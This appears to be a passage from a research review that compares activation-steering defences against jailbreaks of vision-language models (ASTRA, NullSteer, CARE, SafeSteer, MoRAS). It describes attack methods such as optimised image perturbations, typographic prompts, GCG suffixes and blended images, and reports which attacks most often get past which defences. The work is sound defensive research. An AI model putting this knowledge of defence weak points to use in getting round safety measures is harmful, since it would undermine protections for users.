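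In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) removed some of the differences between the harmful and harmless inputs. They took 160 harmful requests from *MM-SafetyBench*, in which the harmful content is in the image, and 160 ordinary requests from LLaVA's training data. They made versions of the harmless inputs in the benchmark's three picture formats. They also made a text-only copy of every input by replacing the picture with a caption.

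Zou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 activations from text-only versions of the inputs. In the middle layers, it separated harmful from harmless inputs with about 90% accuracy. With images, accuracy was only about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The text-trained classifier labelled about 95% of the harmless inputs with images as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. They conclude that adding an image shifts activations towards the safe side, so the model underestimates the danger.

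Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, dispute this. They argue that such data move the harmful content from the text into the picture, so the altered wording may cause the jailbreak, and that an abstract harm such as fraud is hard to recognise in a picture. In their own tests, they kept the written request openly harmful. Linear classifiers in the middle and deep layers of three VLMs then separated harmless, refused and jailbroken inputs almost perfectly. Many jailbroken answers also included a safety warning. In their view, the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse.

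Their near-perfect result has the opposite weakness, because a classifier can separate the two groups without using the picture if only one contains openly harmful text. The split between refused and jailbroken inputs is more informative because both groups contain harmful text, although it may just reflect which topics the model refuses more readily.

Each account may be correct for a different kind of attack. The model may miss harm that appears only in the image, but recognise harm stated in the text and answer anyway. Wei and colleagues also found the warnings in answers to requests whose harmful content was in the image, which is some evidence against this division.

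### Shifts caused by the image

Both groups also measured how far an image moves the activation of a given request. This design is better controlled because each request is compared with itself.

Zou and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the captioned copies from the average for the versions with pictures. They compared this shift with the direction from harmful to harmless text. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7 for requests that jailbroke the model and below 0.2 for requests that failed. Blank images also produced some shift towards the safe side, so part of the effect does not depend on what the picture shows.

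Wei and colleagues removed the image and measured the shift along a direction running from the average refused input to the average jailbroken one. Jailbroken inputs shifted further along it than refused ones, and harmless inputs hardly shifted. This result partly follows from defining the direction as the difference between refused and jailbroken inputs. But they computed the direction from the HADES dataset alone, and the pattern also appeared on MM-SafetyBench and four other attacks, where it was not guaranteed.

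They then kept the request fixed and covered HADES pictures with random noise at four strengths, from light noise to nothing but noise. As more of the harmful picture became visible, both the shift and the attack success rate rose. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across datasets because the experimenters changed the image themselves. It shows that harmful meaning in a picture contributes to the shift.

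However, random noise of this kind only hides meaning, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of optimised noise. LoD detects perturbation attacks with an AUROC of at least 0.97 on every model, even against MM-Vet2, but those attacks all accompany harmful requests. Its layer classifiers were trained only on requests without optimised noise, so they may be responding to the request rather than the perturbation. HADES, one of the attacks in Wei and colleagues' tests, is gradient-based, but it combines its perturbations with harmful pictures.

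ASTRA derives its harmful direction from perturbed photographs, so it matters whether its gate detects the perturbations or harmful requests. A gate that detects perturbations could miss a harmful request printed in an unperturbed image, while one that detects harmful requests could trigger steering even when the image is harmless.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

For structured attacks, the harmful and harmless inputs should share the typed question and the font, layout and length of the printed text. They should also share a subject, because otherwise a gate could pass the test by recognising the topic. Safe storage of fireworks and making a bomb would be a harder pair to separate than pizza dough and weapons.

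Testing separation on perturbation attacks requires four conditions that use the same photographs, with harmful and harmless questions each paired with optimised noise and with random noise at the same ε. If the risk score depends only on the question, the gate is detecting harmful text. If optimised noise also raises the score for harmless questions, the gate is detecting the perturbation. Most of these studies in effect compare only harmful questions with optimised noise against harmless questions with clean images, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

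The test should also draw its harmless inputs from sources that the gate's designers did not use, and measure false alarms at the threshold the defence would apply. AUROC averages over all thresholds and does not account for how rare attacks are. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, a gate that catches every attack but also opens for 1% of harmless inputs would steer about ten harmless inputs for every attack.

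### Detecting harm and changing the answer

Even a perfectly matched comparison would show only that a gate can detect harmful inputs, not that pushing activations along the separating direction changes the model's answer. Harmful and harmless inputs can differ along a direction that later layers barely use.

Fu and colleagues went beyond correlation by disabling parts of the model. Blocking layers 12–14 of Qwen2.5-VL, or layers around 16–18 of LLaVA-OneVision, raised the attack success rate markedly. They describe these layers as containing pathways that mediate unsafe behaviour, but if attacks succeed more often without them, the layers must be helping the model refuse. In LLaVA-OneVision they also disabled the two kinds of module separately, using requests about physical harm. Skipping the feed-forward modules raised the attack success rate much more than making attention uniform, so that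 each token draws equally on the others. (The paper's later discussion describes the same effect as a reduction.)

Skipping a module is more severe than making attention uniform, because it deletes the module's whole output, while uniform attention still passes information between tokens. Both interventions also disturb far more than one direction, so they show that these parts of the model matter for refusal, but not that CARE's harmful subspace does. As further support, Fu and colleagues found that feed-forward activations varied more across MM-Vet questions than attention activations did. All 200 questions were harmless, so this is little evidence of whether harmful inputs separate from harmless ones.

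The best layers for detecting attacks may be poor ones for steering. SafeSteer's classifier uses the last few layers and ranks attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly, but Zeng and colleagues found that steering LLaVA-1.5 worked best near layer 15 and that steering the final layers degraded its answers. Zou and colleagues, who remove the safety-related part of the shift caused by the image, found that correcting only the last ten layers left the attack success rate high.

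A comparison by Park and colleagues most clearly separates detecting harmful inputs from controlling the model's response. At layer 14 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they added the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless written requests, scaled by MoRAS's risk score. The model complied with 56.8% of *FigStep* requests, only 2.5 percentage points fewer than with no defence. When they used the same risk score to move activations towards the harmful-request average, compliance fell to 12.2%. The two updates differ in both length and direction, so the test does not show which of these lowered compliance.

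## Controlled tests on the attacks the defences were built for

A gate that detects attacks is useful only if the steering it triggers changes the model's answers. The easiest test for a defence uses new examples of the attack it was built from, because the defender knows the attack's type and budget in advance.

### ASTRA's main experiment

Wang and colleagues made 30 adversarial test images for each attack type and budget. For the Jailbreak attack, they took 110 harmful requests from AdvBench and Anthropic's published red-teaming prompts. For the Toxicity attack, they took 100 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, which the model had to continue. They paired each prompt with a randomly chosen adversarial image. They chose the steering strength α using a separate set of images and prompts, with attacks of the same type and budget. Park and colleagues consider this tuning, which the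 defender has to repeat for each model, one of ASTRA's main drawbacks.

The experiment compared ASTRA with five other defences. Self-reminder adds a safety instruction to the prompt. JailGuard alters the image several times and checks whether the model's nine answers disagree. ECSO converts images it classifies as unsafe into text, so that the language model's safety training can take effect. Refusal Pairs and Jailbreak Templates are steering vectors computed from text alone. The table gives the ASR, in percent, at two of the four budgets.

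| | MiniGPT-4, 16/255 | MiniGPT-4, 64/255 | Qwen2-VL, 16/255 | Qwen2-VL, 64/255 | LLaVA-1.5, 16/255 | LLaVA-1.5, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image, no defence | 24.55 | 24.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.64 | 13.64 |
| Adversarial image, no defence | 44.55 | 49.09 | 67.27 | 71.82 | 51.82 | 55.45 |
| Self-reminder | 35.45 | 41.82 | 50.00 | 40.00 | 28.18 | 22.73 |
| JailGuard | 30.00 | 27.27 | 19.09 | 21.82 | 23.64 | 30.00 |
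| ECSO | 40.91 | 29.09 | 30.00 | 31.82 | 24.55 | 14.55 |
| Refusal Pairs | 20.00 | 17.27 | 29.09 | 21.82 | 23.64 | 20.00 |
| Jailbreak Templates | 33.64 | 38.18 | 68.18 | 65.45 | 23.64 | 20.00 |
| ASTRA | 9.09 | 15.46 | 6.06 | 18.18 | 4.55 | 13.64 |

At ε = 16/255, ASTRA outperforms the best competing defence by 11 to 19 percentage points. At 64/255, its lead is less than four points on every model, although the best competing defence is not always the same. Against unconstrained attacks on Qwen2-VL, ASTRA and JailGuard tie at 15.45%.

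With an unaltered photograph (first row), MiniGPT-4 complied with about a quarter of the requests. ASTRA brought the rate well below that, so it also stopped requests that would have succeeded without an attack. Qwen2-VL refused every request that came with an unaltered photograph. Under attack, it still complied with 5% to 18% of requests with ASTRA, depending on the budget, so the defence did not fully undo the effect of the perturbation.

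Wang and colleagues conclude from the text-derived vectors that text and image jailbreaks work by different mechanisms. This fits the Qwen2-VL results, where Jailbreak Templates had almost no effect. But on LLaVA-1.5, the same method more than halved the ASR at both budgets in the table. The text-derived methods also seem to have used fixed steering, so the comparison may have changed the gate as well as the source of the vector.

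ASTRA did less well against Toxicity attacks on LLaVA-1.5. At ε = 16/255, it lowered the average toxicity score from 39.73% to 11.30% on MiniGPT-4 and from 50.50% to 15.52% on Qwen2-VL, but on LLaVA-1.5 the score fell from 83.70% to only 36.02%. At 64/255, the defended LLaVA-1.5 still scored 43.13%, higher than the 30.65% that the undefended MiniGPT-4 scored with an ordinary photograph.

LLaVA-1.5 already scored 75.00% for toxicity with ordinary photographs, and the attack at 16/255 added less than nine points, so most of the toxicity in its answers does not come from the perturbation. Against unconstrained attacks, ASTRA lowered Qwen2-VL's score to 0.07%, far below the 38.52% that the undefended model scored with an ordinary photograph. Because the prompts were provocative sentence openings, a score that low suggests that the model had mostly stopped continuing the sentences.

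### NullSteer and the limits of 110 prompts

Zhu and colleagues tested NullSteer with the same three models, prompt sources and budgets. At ε = 16/255, its ASR was 7.62% on MiniGPT-4, 4.21% on Qwen2-VL and 3.18% on LLaVA-1.5. Its ASR was lower than ASTRA's in all 12 combinations of model and budget, by 0.45 to 2.46 percentage points. Its toxicity scores were also lower throughout, and were again highest on LLaVA-1.5, at 32.55% for the smallest budget.

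These gaps are too small for a test of this size to detect reliably. ASTRA's 9.09% on MiniGPT-4 means that 10 of 110 prompts succeeded. If the prompts are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) is about 5% to 16%, and the interval for NullSteer's 7.62% is about 4% to 14%. Detecting a true difference of this size with 80% probability would require about 5,500 prompts for each defence.

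The comparison with the undefended model is much more certain. Attacks on that model succeeded 44.55% of the time, with an interval of about 36% to 54%, far above the rate for either defence. ASTRA probably does outperform Refusal Pairs in the same column, with 10 successful attacks against 22, but the difference is only 2.3 standard errors. All these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the 110 prompts share 30 images and a weak image affects every prompt paired with it.

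NullSteer's lead is at least consistent, since it won all 12 comparisons. However, the comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same prompts across budgets and models. If they were independent, one of two equally good defences would win all 12 by chance only about once in 2,000 tries.

The scores for the undefended models, ASTRA and the other rival defences almost exactly match those Wang and colleagues published. Zhu and colleagues presumably copied them, because the models choose their words partly at random and a new run would be unlikely to reproduce the scores so closely. Two separate tests of this size would typically differ by about four points through chance alone, yet the 12 gaps all fall within a range of two points. Using identical prompts and images in both tests would reduce the chance variation, but Zhu and colleagues do not say that they did this.

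The scores do not correspond to whole numbers of prompts either. A single run on 110 prompts can give 7.27% or 8.18%, but not 7.62%, and no average of 12 or fewer runs gives that figure. ASTRA's 6.06% is not a whole number of prompts, but it fits an average of three runs. Zhu and colleagues may have averaged many runs or calculated the rate in another way that they do not describe. The safest reading is that NullSteer performs about as well as ASTRA on these attacks.

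### CARE on newer models

Fu and colleagues tested CARE on LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge. The table gives their results in percent, with the PGD scores averaged over the four budgets.

| | LLaVA-OneVision, no defence | ASTRA | CARE | Qwen2.5-VL, no defence | ASTRA | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV | 45.71 | 11.98 | 7.03 | 20.00 | 12.30 | 6.55 |
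| *MM-SafetyBench* | 36.48 | 15.37 | 9.13 | 36.29 | 15.57 | 8.72 |
| PGD, Jailbreak | 64.8 | 17.7 | 12.7 | 72.2 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| PGD, Toxicity | 60.2 | 17.1 | 12.9 | 59.2 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

CARE's advantage is clearest on the two benchmarks of structured attacks and other jailbreaks. All four tests resemble attacks that CARE learned from. If Fu and colleagues built ASTRA's vectors from perturbed photographs alone, as its designers did, the first two tests were less similar to the data ASTRA learned from. Against PGD Toxicity attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, ASTRA scored lower than CARE at three of the four budgets.

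Some of CARE's figures differ between tables. The undefended LLaVA-OneVision complied with 45.71% of JailBreakV requests in the main results but 22.03% in the component test. CARE's score is 7.03% in both, so its reduction is either 39 points or 15. For Jailbreak images at 64/255 on the same model, CARE scores 8.46% in one table and 15.12% in the other. This second gap is larger than most of the differences between CARE and ASTRA.

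### What each part of ASTRA contributes

Wang and colleagues changed parts of ASTRA one at a time on Qwen2-VL. One change replaced the vector built from the 15 selected tokens with one built from the whole image, and another dropped the calibration activation. The table lists the attack success rate (ASR) for Jailbreak attacks. Without a defence, the ASR was 67.27% at ε = 16/255 and 76.36% for unconstrained attacks.

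| Source of vector | 16/255, no calibration | 16/255, calibrated | Unconstrained, no calibration | Unconstrained, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 60.91 | 46.82 | 75.45 | 22.73 |
| Selected tokens | 50.00 | 6.06 | 72.73 | 15.45 |

At the smallest budget, token selection alone lowers the ASR by 17 points, calibration alone by 20, and the two together by 61. The larger combined effect makes sense because the defence uses one vector as both detector and correction, and a good direction achieves little if the gate measures its angle from the wrong centre. For unconstrained attacks, calibration accounts for most of the benefit, perhaps because the perturbation is so strong that even the whole-image vector captures it.

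Some of calibration's apparent benefit may come from the two printed formulas producing pushes of different lengths. A larger α might have offset that difference.

As a control, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful direction with random noise, and the ASR stayed at 64.55%, which they take as evidence that the direction matters. But the random vector also controlled the gate, and in a space of 3,584 dimensions an activation's cosine with a random vector is nearly always close to zero, so the defence would have pushed only weakly. A stronger control would keep ASTRA's gate and apply a push of the same length in a random direction. Without it, the results don't show how much of ASTRA's success comes from the direction of the push and how much from a push strong enough to disrupt the answer.

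### Components of NullSteer and CARE

Zhu and colleagues tested the terms of NullSteer's loss on MiniGPT-4 under unconstrained attack. The attack success rate (ASR) was 7.32% with the full method, 8.36% without the harmful-direction term, and 8.57% without the refusal target. Each increase is little more than one prompt in 110, so the test gives almost no information about which term matters. With no components, the ASR is listed as 34.55%, although the main results list 53.64% for the undefended model.

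The version without a refusal target keeps only the harmful-direction term of the loss. With the sign error in the printed formula, this term would push activations towards jailbroken behaviour. The ASR of 8.57% suggests that either the code used the intended sign or a large push in almost any direction breaks the attack.

None of these versions removes the projection that gives NullSteer its name. The closest test varies the number of benign activations, which changes how much of the space the method protects. With few activations the projection protects very little, but Zhu and colleagues describe the resulting loss on ordinary questions as minor. The projection may therefore contribute less on these benchmarks than the theory suggests.

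CARE found that its image and text subspaces each mattered most against attacks that used the matching kind of input. On Qwen2.5-VL, removing the image subspace raised the toxicity score under PGD at 64/255 from 4.60% to 46.13%, while removing the text subspace raised it only to 15.51%. On JailBreakV, which includes jailbreaks written as text, removing the text subspace raised the ASR from 6.55% to 14.30%, while removing the image subspace raised it to 10.71%.

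Deleting a random subspace left the ASR about the same as with no defence. This control has a weakness similar to ASTRA's, because 256 random directions contain only a small part of an activation, and the learned directions may contain much more.

Fu and colleagues also tested which layers to steer. Steering the middle layers gave the lowest average ASR on both Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. On Qwen2.5-VL, the advantage over the early layers was negligible (11.5% against 12.1%), and the late layers gave 13.8%. On LLaVA-OneVision, the middle layers gave 21.7% and the early layers 26.8%.

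### How much of SafeSteer is steering

Zeng and colleagues tested SafeSteer on LLaVA-1.5 by adding its components one at a time. They used 320 attacks, 40 for each of eight input types, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 201 | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every input | 68 | 9.2 |
| Prefix only when the classifier detects harm | 68 | 27.8 |
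| Raw steering vector added | 43 | 28.0 |
| Vector refined with the safety subspace | 35 | 29.7 |
| Strength set by the classifier | 19 | 29.8 |

The full defence prevents 182 of the 201 attacks that would otherwise succeed, which lowers the attack success rate from 62.8% to 5.9%. The prefix, a short piece of text, prevents 133 attacks on its own, about 73% of the total reduction. Restricting the prefix to flagged inputs restores usefulness but prevents no further attacks, so the three steering steps account for the remaining 27%.

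These shares depend on the order in which Zeng and colleagues added the pieces. They added steering last, so it could only stop attacks that the prefix had missed, and it stopped 49 of those 68. It might have stopped many more if they had added it first, but the experiment did not include steering without the prefix.

Refining the vector with the safety subspace, which the paper presents as its main technical innovation, prevented eight more attacks. That is 2.5% of the 320 attacks in the test set, or about one standard error for a difference between two separate samples of that size. Both runs used the same attacks, which makes the comparison more precise, but the gain is still small.

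A safety instruction is also a strong baseline in some of the other experiments. On LLaVA-1.5 at ε = 16/255, Self-reminder achieved half of ASTRA's reduction in ASR. *VLM-GUARD* used the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. On 100 requests that depended on both image and text, Self-reminder lowered the ASR from 72% to 10%, and the steering defence lowered it to 6%. When the harmful request was in the text and the image was blank, Self-reminder lowered the ASR only from 34% to 32%, while the steering defence again lowered it to 6%. An improvement should therefore be attributed to steering only if the defence beats a good safety instruction as well as the undefended model.

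### Safe answers that are not refusals

The HarmBench classifier checks whether an answer carries out the harmful request, so an answer that ignores the request counts as safe. This is reasonable for a measure of harm, but it means that a low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show that the model recognised the request as harmful, or even that it could still follow the conversation.

Wang and colleagues print nine sample answers from models defended by ASTRA, one for each of three types of attack on three models. Only three clearly object to the request. Four describe the picture, including all three from LLaVA-1.5, and the other two say the model does not understand or needs more information. In one case LLaVA-1.5 starts to continue an insulting sentence, breaks off mid-word and describes a lizard. Nine chosen examples can't show how common such answers are, but they fit the concern that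 ASTRA steers the model so strongly that it loses the topic of the question.

The other measurements would mostly miss this problem. Wang and colleagues use perplexity to check that the defended models give valid answers to attacks, but a fluent description of a lizard has low perplexity even when it is irrelevant. Under Jailbreak attacks, perplexity rose from 3.68 to 8.59 on LLaVA-1.5 and by about two points on the other models, and they consider these increases reasonable.

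XSTest has a similar gap, because Wang and colleagues score it by searching the answer for set phrases. If those phrases are typical refusals, an irrelevant answer counts as compliance. A model that described the picture in reply to every prompt would then have an ASR of zero and a perfect XSTest score. MM-Vet would reveal the failure only if it also occurred with ordinary images.

*VLM-GUARD* sets a stricter standard, under which only a natural refusal counts as a safe response. But it measures ASR with Llama Guard and quality with perplexity, which do not fully enforce that standard. A better test would sort answers into compliance, refusal and irrelevance. It would also pair adversarial images with harmless questions to check whether the defended model can still answer them.

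### Ordinary use and speed

With ordinary images, the steering defences did little harm to performance on most of the benchmarks their designers used. ASTRA changed the MM-Vet score from 19.40 to 20.62 on MiniGPT-4, from 32.62 to 30.55 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 49.13 to 48.66 on Qwen2-VL, and it moved MMBench and XSTest by less than one point. NullSteer's MM-Vet scores on the same models were 21.05, 31.20 and 49.02. Wang and colleagues used only 100 questions from MM-Vet and 200 from MMBench, so changes of a point or two could be chance. SafeSteer's MM-Vet score fell by 0.3 points on MiniGPT-4 and 0.1 on Qwen2.5-VL, but rose on LLaVA-1.5. CARE did clearer harm. It lowered MM-Vet by 5.73% on Qwen2.5-VL and 3.16% on LLaVA-OneVision, and raised refusals of harmless but alarming prompts from the OR-Bench collection from 15.09% to 21.9%. *VLM-GUARD* reports perplexity but no score for ordinary questions.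 ASTRA and NullSteer added less than 0.6 milliseconds per token on every model, while generating the token itself took 27 to 173 milliseconds. JailGuard took about nine times as long as the undefended model, and ECSO nearly three times as long.

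## Tests on image attacks the defence had not seen

ASTRA's main results come from attacks of the same type and budget as those used to build its steering vector. An attacker could instead choose a different picture, use another optimiser or use no pixel noise. Changing the optimiser is a mild test because PGD, Auto-PGD and MI-FGSM all follow the model's gradients towards a chosen answer and keep the change to each pixel within the same bound ε. Auto-PGD sets its own step sizes and MI-FGSM adds momentum, but both produce the same kind of image as PGD. A structured attack is a harder test because its image contains no optimised noise.

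### ASTRA on new pictures, optimisers and attack types

Wang and colleagues tested the vector built from Jailbreak images at ε = 16/255, at the strength they had already tuned for it, on perturbation, structured and text-only attacks. For the perturbation attacks, they used 12 pictures unlike the original photographs, including stripes, sketches and paintings, with 55 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They optimised these attacks on the same 55 requests they used for scoring, which favours the attacker. For the structured attacks, they used 80 *MM-SafetyBench* questions in each of its three image formats. The text-only attack, GCG, adds an optimised string of characters to the request.

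The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, with all perturbation attacks at ε = 16/255.

| Attack | MiniGPT-4, no defence | ASTRA | Qwen2-VL, no defence | ASTRA | LLaVA-1.5, no defence | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, new pictures | 70.91 | 5.45 | 74.55 | 21.82 | 69.09 | 1.82 |
| Auto-PGD | 74.55 | 5.45 | 76.37 | 15.76 | 80.60 | 1.21 |
| MI-FGSM | 78.18 | 16.37 | 80.00 | 18.18 | 87.28 | 0.00 |
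| Generated picture | 13.75 | 3.75 | 20.00 | 11.25 | 18.75 | 8.75 |
| Printed words | 43.75 | 11.25 | 38.75 | 33.75 | 22.50 | 6.25 |
| Picture with printed words | 43.25 | 8.75 | 61.25 | 40.00 | 55.00 | 25.00 |
| GCG, text only | 58.18 | 9.09 | 81.82 | 30.91 | 92.73 | 14.55 |

ASTRA transfers well to new optimisers. On LLaVA-1.5, fewer than 2% of attacks succeed with any of the three, and doubling the budget to 32/255 doesn't change that. On Qwen2-VL, changing the optimiser makes less difference than changing the pictures and requests. With PGD at the same budget, 21.82% of attacks succeed in this test, compared with 6.06% in the main experiment. That gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

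On Qwen2-VL, ASTRA works least well against structured attacks, which are among the easiest to make. When the image combined a picture with printed words, ASTRA reduced the number of successful attacks from 49 of 80 to 32, a real but limited improvement. With printed words alone, the number fell only from 31 to 27, which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues also tested vectors across perturbation budgets, using photographs from the same ImageNet classes. A vector built at one budget generally protected against attacks at others, although a vector built from unconstrained images worked less well against constrained attacks. Matching the budgets more closely does not always lower the ASR. Zhu and colleagues report an ASR of 9.0% for NullSteer when they built it from images at 16/255 and attacked at 64/255. When they built it at 64/255 and attacked at the same budget, the ASR ranged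 from 11.48% to 15.82% across the three models.

### NullSteer and CARE

Zhu and colleagues repeated ASTRA's transfer test with NullSteer. NullSteer's scores were usually slightly lower than the ones published for ASTRA, but it had the same weak points. On Qwen2-VL, its ASR was 38.50% for pictures with printed words and 32.53% for printed words alone. Each score is within about one question of ASTRA's, since one question in 80 is 1.25 percentage points. Some differences amount to less than one request. On LLaVA-1.5, ASTRA's ASR against PGD was 1.82%, which is one request in 55, and NullSteer's was 1.74%, which is slightly less than one request.

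The two defences have different update rules, but both learn what an attack looks like from perturbed photographs, so the training data is a likely reason for their shared weakness.

CARE beat ASTRA on *MM-SafetyBench*, but this is only partly a test on unseen attacks, because the benchmark's printed words resemble the *FigStep* images that CARE learned from. Fu and colleagues found that CARE stopped more than 85% of attacks in most of the eight categories of harm, across all three image formats. Their test of unseen attacks used Auto-PGD, which changes the optimiser but not the kind of attack.

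### One harmful direction or one shared objective

Wang and colleagues suggest that ASTRA transfers because its vector captures "a common harmful feature direction" that is present regardless of how an attack triggers the behaviour. If all jailbreaks of a model depended equally on that direction, ASTRA should stop a similar share of each attack's successes. The shares are fairly similar on MiniGPT-4, where ASTRA stops 73% to 80% of successful structured attacks, 84% of GCG attacks and 79% to 93% of perturbation attacks. On Qwen2-VL, however, they range from 13% for printed words to 82% for PGD at 32/255.

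On Qwen2-VL, a vector learned from images works better against GCG, a text attack, than against words printed in an image. This fits a narrower explanation, that the vector may represent pressure to begin by agreeing, which optimised images and optimised text would share. PGD and GCG change the input in different ways, but both optimise it to produce a compliant response. ASTRA also selects its visual tokens by how much they raise the probability of an answer starting with "Sure". A printed request isn't optimised this way. The explanation doesn't account for MiniGPT-4, where printed words were little harder to stop than GCG.

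Successful transfer is also weaker evidence for a common direction than it seems, because ASTRA steers strongly even when the cosine is small. An attack that aligns only slightly with the vector could trigger enough steering to disrupt the answer, even if that direction had little to do with why the attack worked.

A successful attack is also ambiguous, since the gate may have stayed shut or the push may not have changed the answer. A researcher could distinguish the two by bypassing the gate and applying the push to every structured attack. If the attacks then failed, the direction would be useful and the problem would be in the gate.

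A comparison by Fu and colleagues provides some support for the idea that text and image attacks share a direction. SPO-VLM derives its vector from harmful text, yet its ASR against PGD Jailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-VL averaged 11.5% over the four budgets, almost the same as ASTRA's 11.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion by Wang and colleagues that text and image jailbreaks work by different mechanisms. But two other text-derived methods did much worse in the same test (26.8% for CAST and 32.1% for Refusal Pairs), so a vector derived from text does not necessarily transfer to image attacks.

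SPO-VLM's other results show no general advantage over ASTRA. Its ASR was slightly lower than ASTRA's on JailBreakV for both models, but higher on MM-SafetyBench (19.63% versus 15.57% on Qwen2.5-VL) and under PGD Toxicity attacks.

### Eight attacks on three models

Zeng and colleagues, who developed SafeSteer, re-tested ASTRA on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2.5-VL. They took 40 requests about illegal activity from *MM-SafetyBench* and presented each in eight forms: the plain request with a blank image, and seven attacks. Two of the attacks, *FigStep* and the benchmark's own query-relevant images, are structured. BAP, UMK and the attack from Qi and colleagues all optimise the image, and BAP and UMK also manipulate the text. HADES combines optimised noise with harmful pictures, and SI-Attack shuffles the input.

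The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 40.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5, no defence | ASTRA | SafeSteer | MiniGPT-4, no defence | ASTRA | SafeSteer | Qwen2.5-VL, no defence | ASTRA | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 18 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *FigStep* | 39 | 2 | 2 | 21 | 20 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Query-relevant | 37 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
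| SI-Attack | 13 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| Qi and colleagues | 20 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| BAP | 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| UMK | 35 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 37 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| HADES | 23 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total of 320 | 201 | 31 | 19 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 78 | 29 | 12 |

On LLaVA-1.5, ASTRA lowered the average attack success rate from 62.8% to 9.7%. It stopped 69 of the 71 image-optimisation attacks, across three methods, that had succeeded without it, which closely matches its designers' own results. It also stopped most of the structured attacks, but only about half of the HADES attacks.

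SafeSteer did better overall, but ASTRA did better against optimised images. Of the 120 attempts using those three methods, ten succeeded against SafeSteer and two against ASTRA. This is expected because only ASTRA learned its direction from perturbed photographs. SafeSteer's classifier had also trained on JailBreakV, so some of the other attacks may have been more familiar to SafeSteer than to ASTRA.

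ASTRA almost completely failed on MiniGPT-4. Zeng and colleagues report a fall in average ASR from 25.6% to 22.5%, although the individual results for the undefended model average 23.8%. New kinds of attack can't fully explain the failure, because UMK accounted for 37 of the 72 remaining successes, yet ASTRA stopped every UMK attack on the other two models. The steering did affect the model, whose MM-Vet score fell from 23.3 to 19.7. Since ASTRA worsened ordinary answers in this run but stopped few attacks, the vector, the layer or the calibration activation was probably wrong for this model.

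On Qwen2.5-VL, ASTRA lowered the ASR from 24.4% to 9.1%, a net reduction of 49 successful attacks, but 40 of those were UMK attacks. Without UMK, the number of successes fell only from 38 to 29 out of 280. SI-Attack's successes rose from 7 to 13, although with 40 prompts a difference of that size could be due to chance.

Including UMK also changes the ranking of the defences. SCANS, a steering method designed for text models, had an average ASR of 13.1% on Qwen2.5-VL, worse than ASTRA. UMK accounted for 40 of its 42 failures. The other seven attacks accounted for two, compared with 29 for ASTRA and 11 for SafeSteer. The average is useful only if a defender expects to face all eight attacks equally often.

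### MoRAS and a search over ASTRA's settings

Park and colleagues compared MoRAS with ASTRA, AutoSteer and other defences on five models. They put more effort into tuning ASTRA than most developers put into tuning a rival method. For four of the models, they tried ASTRA at layers 12, 14, 16 and 20 with a range of strengths, and chose a combination of layer and strength based on its *FigStep* ASR and MM-Vet score. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, they ran ASTRA's published code without further tuning.

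The attacks came from five sources. SPA-VL contains 265 harmful questions about images, without any special attack method. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench supplied structured attacks. JOOD blends harmless and harmful pictures to make the harmful intent less explicit. The fifth source was a set of images perturbed with the method of Qi and colleagues, with results averaged over four perturbation budgets. MD-Judge, a safety classifier, scored the answers.

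The table gives the ASR in percent for two of the models, followed by their MM-Vet scores.

| Model and defence | SPA-VL | *FigStep* | *MM-SafetyBench* | JOOD | Perturbed images | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 47.2 | 59.3 | 40.1 | 51.6 | 43.1 | 30.5 |
| AutoSteer | 8.3 | 55.0 | 37.6 | 18.7 | 19.8 | 29.3 |
| ASTRA | 41.5 | 14.2 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 17.4 | 29.0 |
| MoRAS | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 14.3 | 30.5 |
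| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, none | 15.1 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 16.7 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| AutoSteer | 0.2 | 2.3 | 15.2 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 47.5 |
| ASTRA | 11.3 | 10.0 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 13.7 | 37.1 |
| MoRAS | 1.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 50.8 |

Across the five models, ASTRA stopped only 3% to 13% of the JOOD attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 46% to 70% of the attacks that used perturbed images. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that ASTRA's vector captures the harmful direction behind every jailbreak. The weakness does not seem to come from the search for settings, because ASTRA's published code gave the same pattern on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, where JOOD's success rate fell only from 48.7% to 43.3%.

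Park and colleagues chose ASTRA's settings partly by its performance on *FigStep*, so *FigStep* was no longer an unseen attack for the four tuned models. But the untuned 13-billion-parameter model did about as well, with a fall from 61.6% to 16.0%, so ASTRA seems to transfer to requests printed in this way, at least on LLaVA-1.5.

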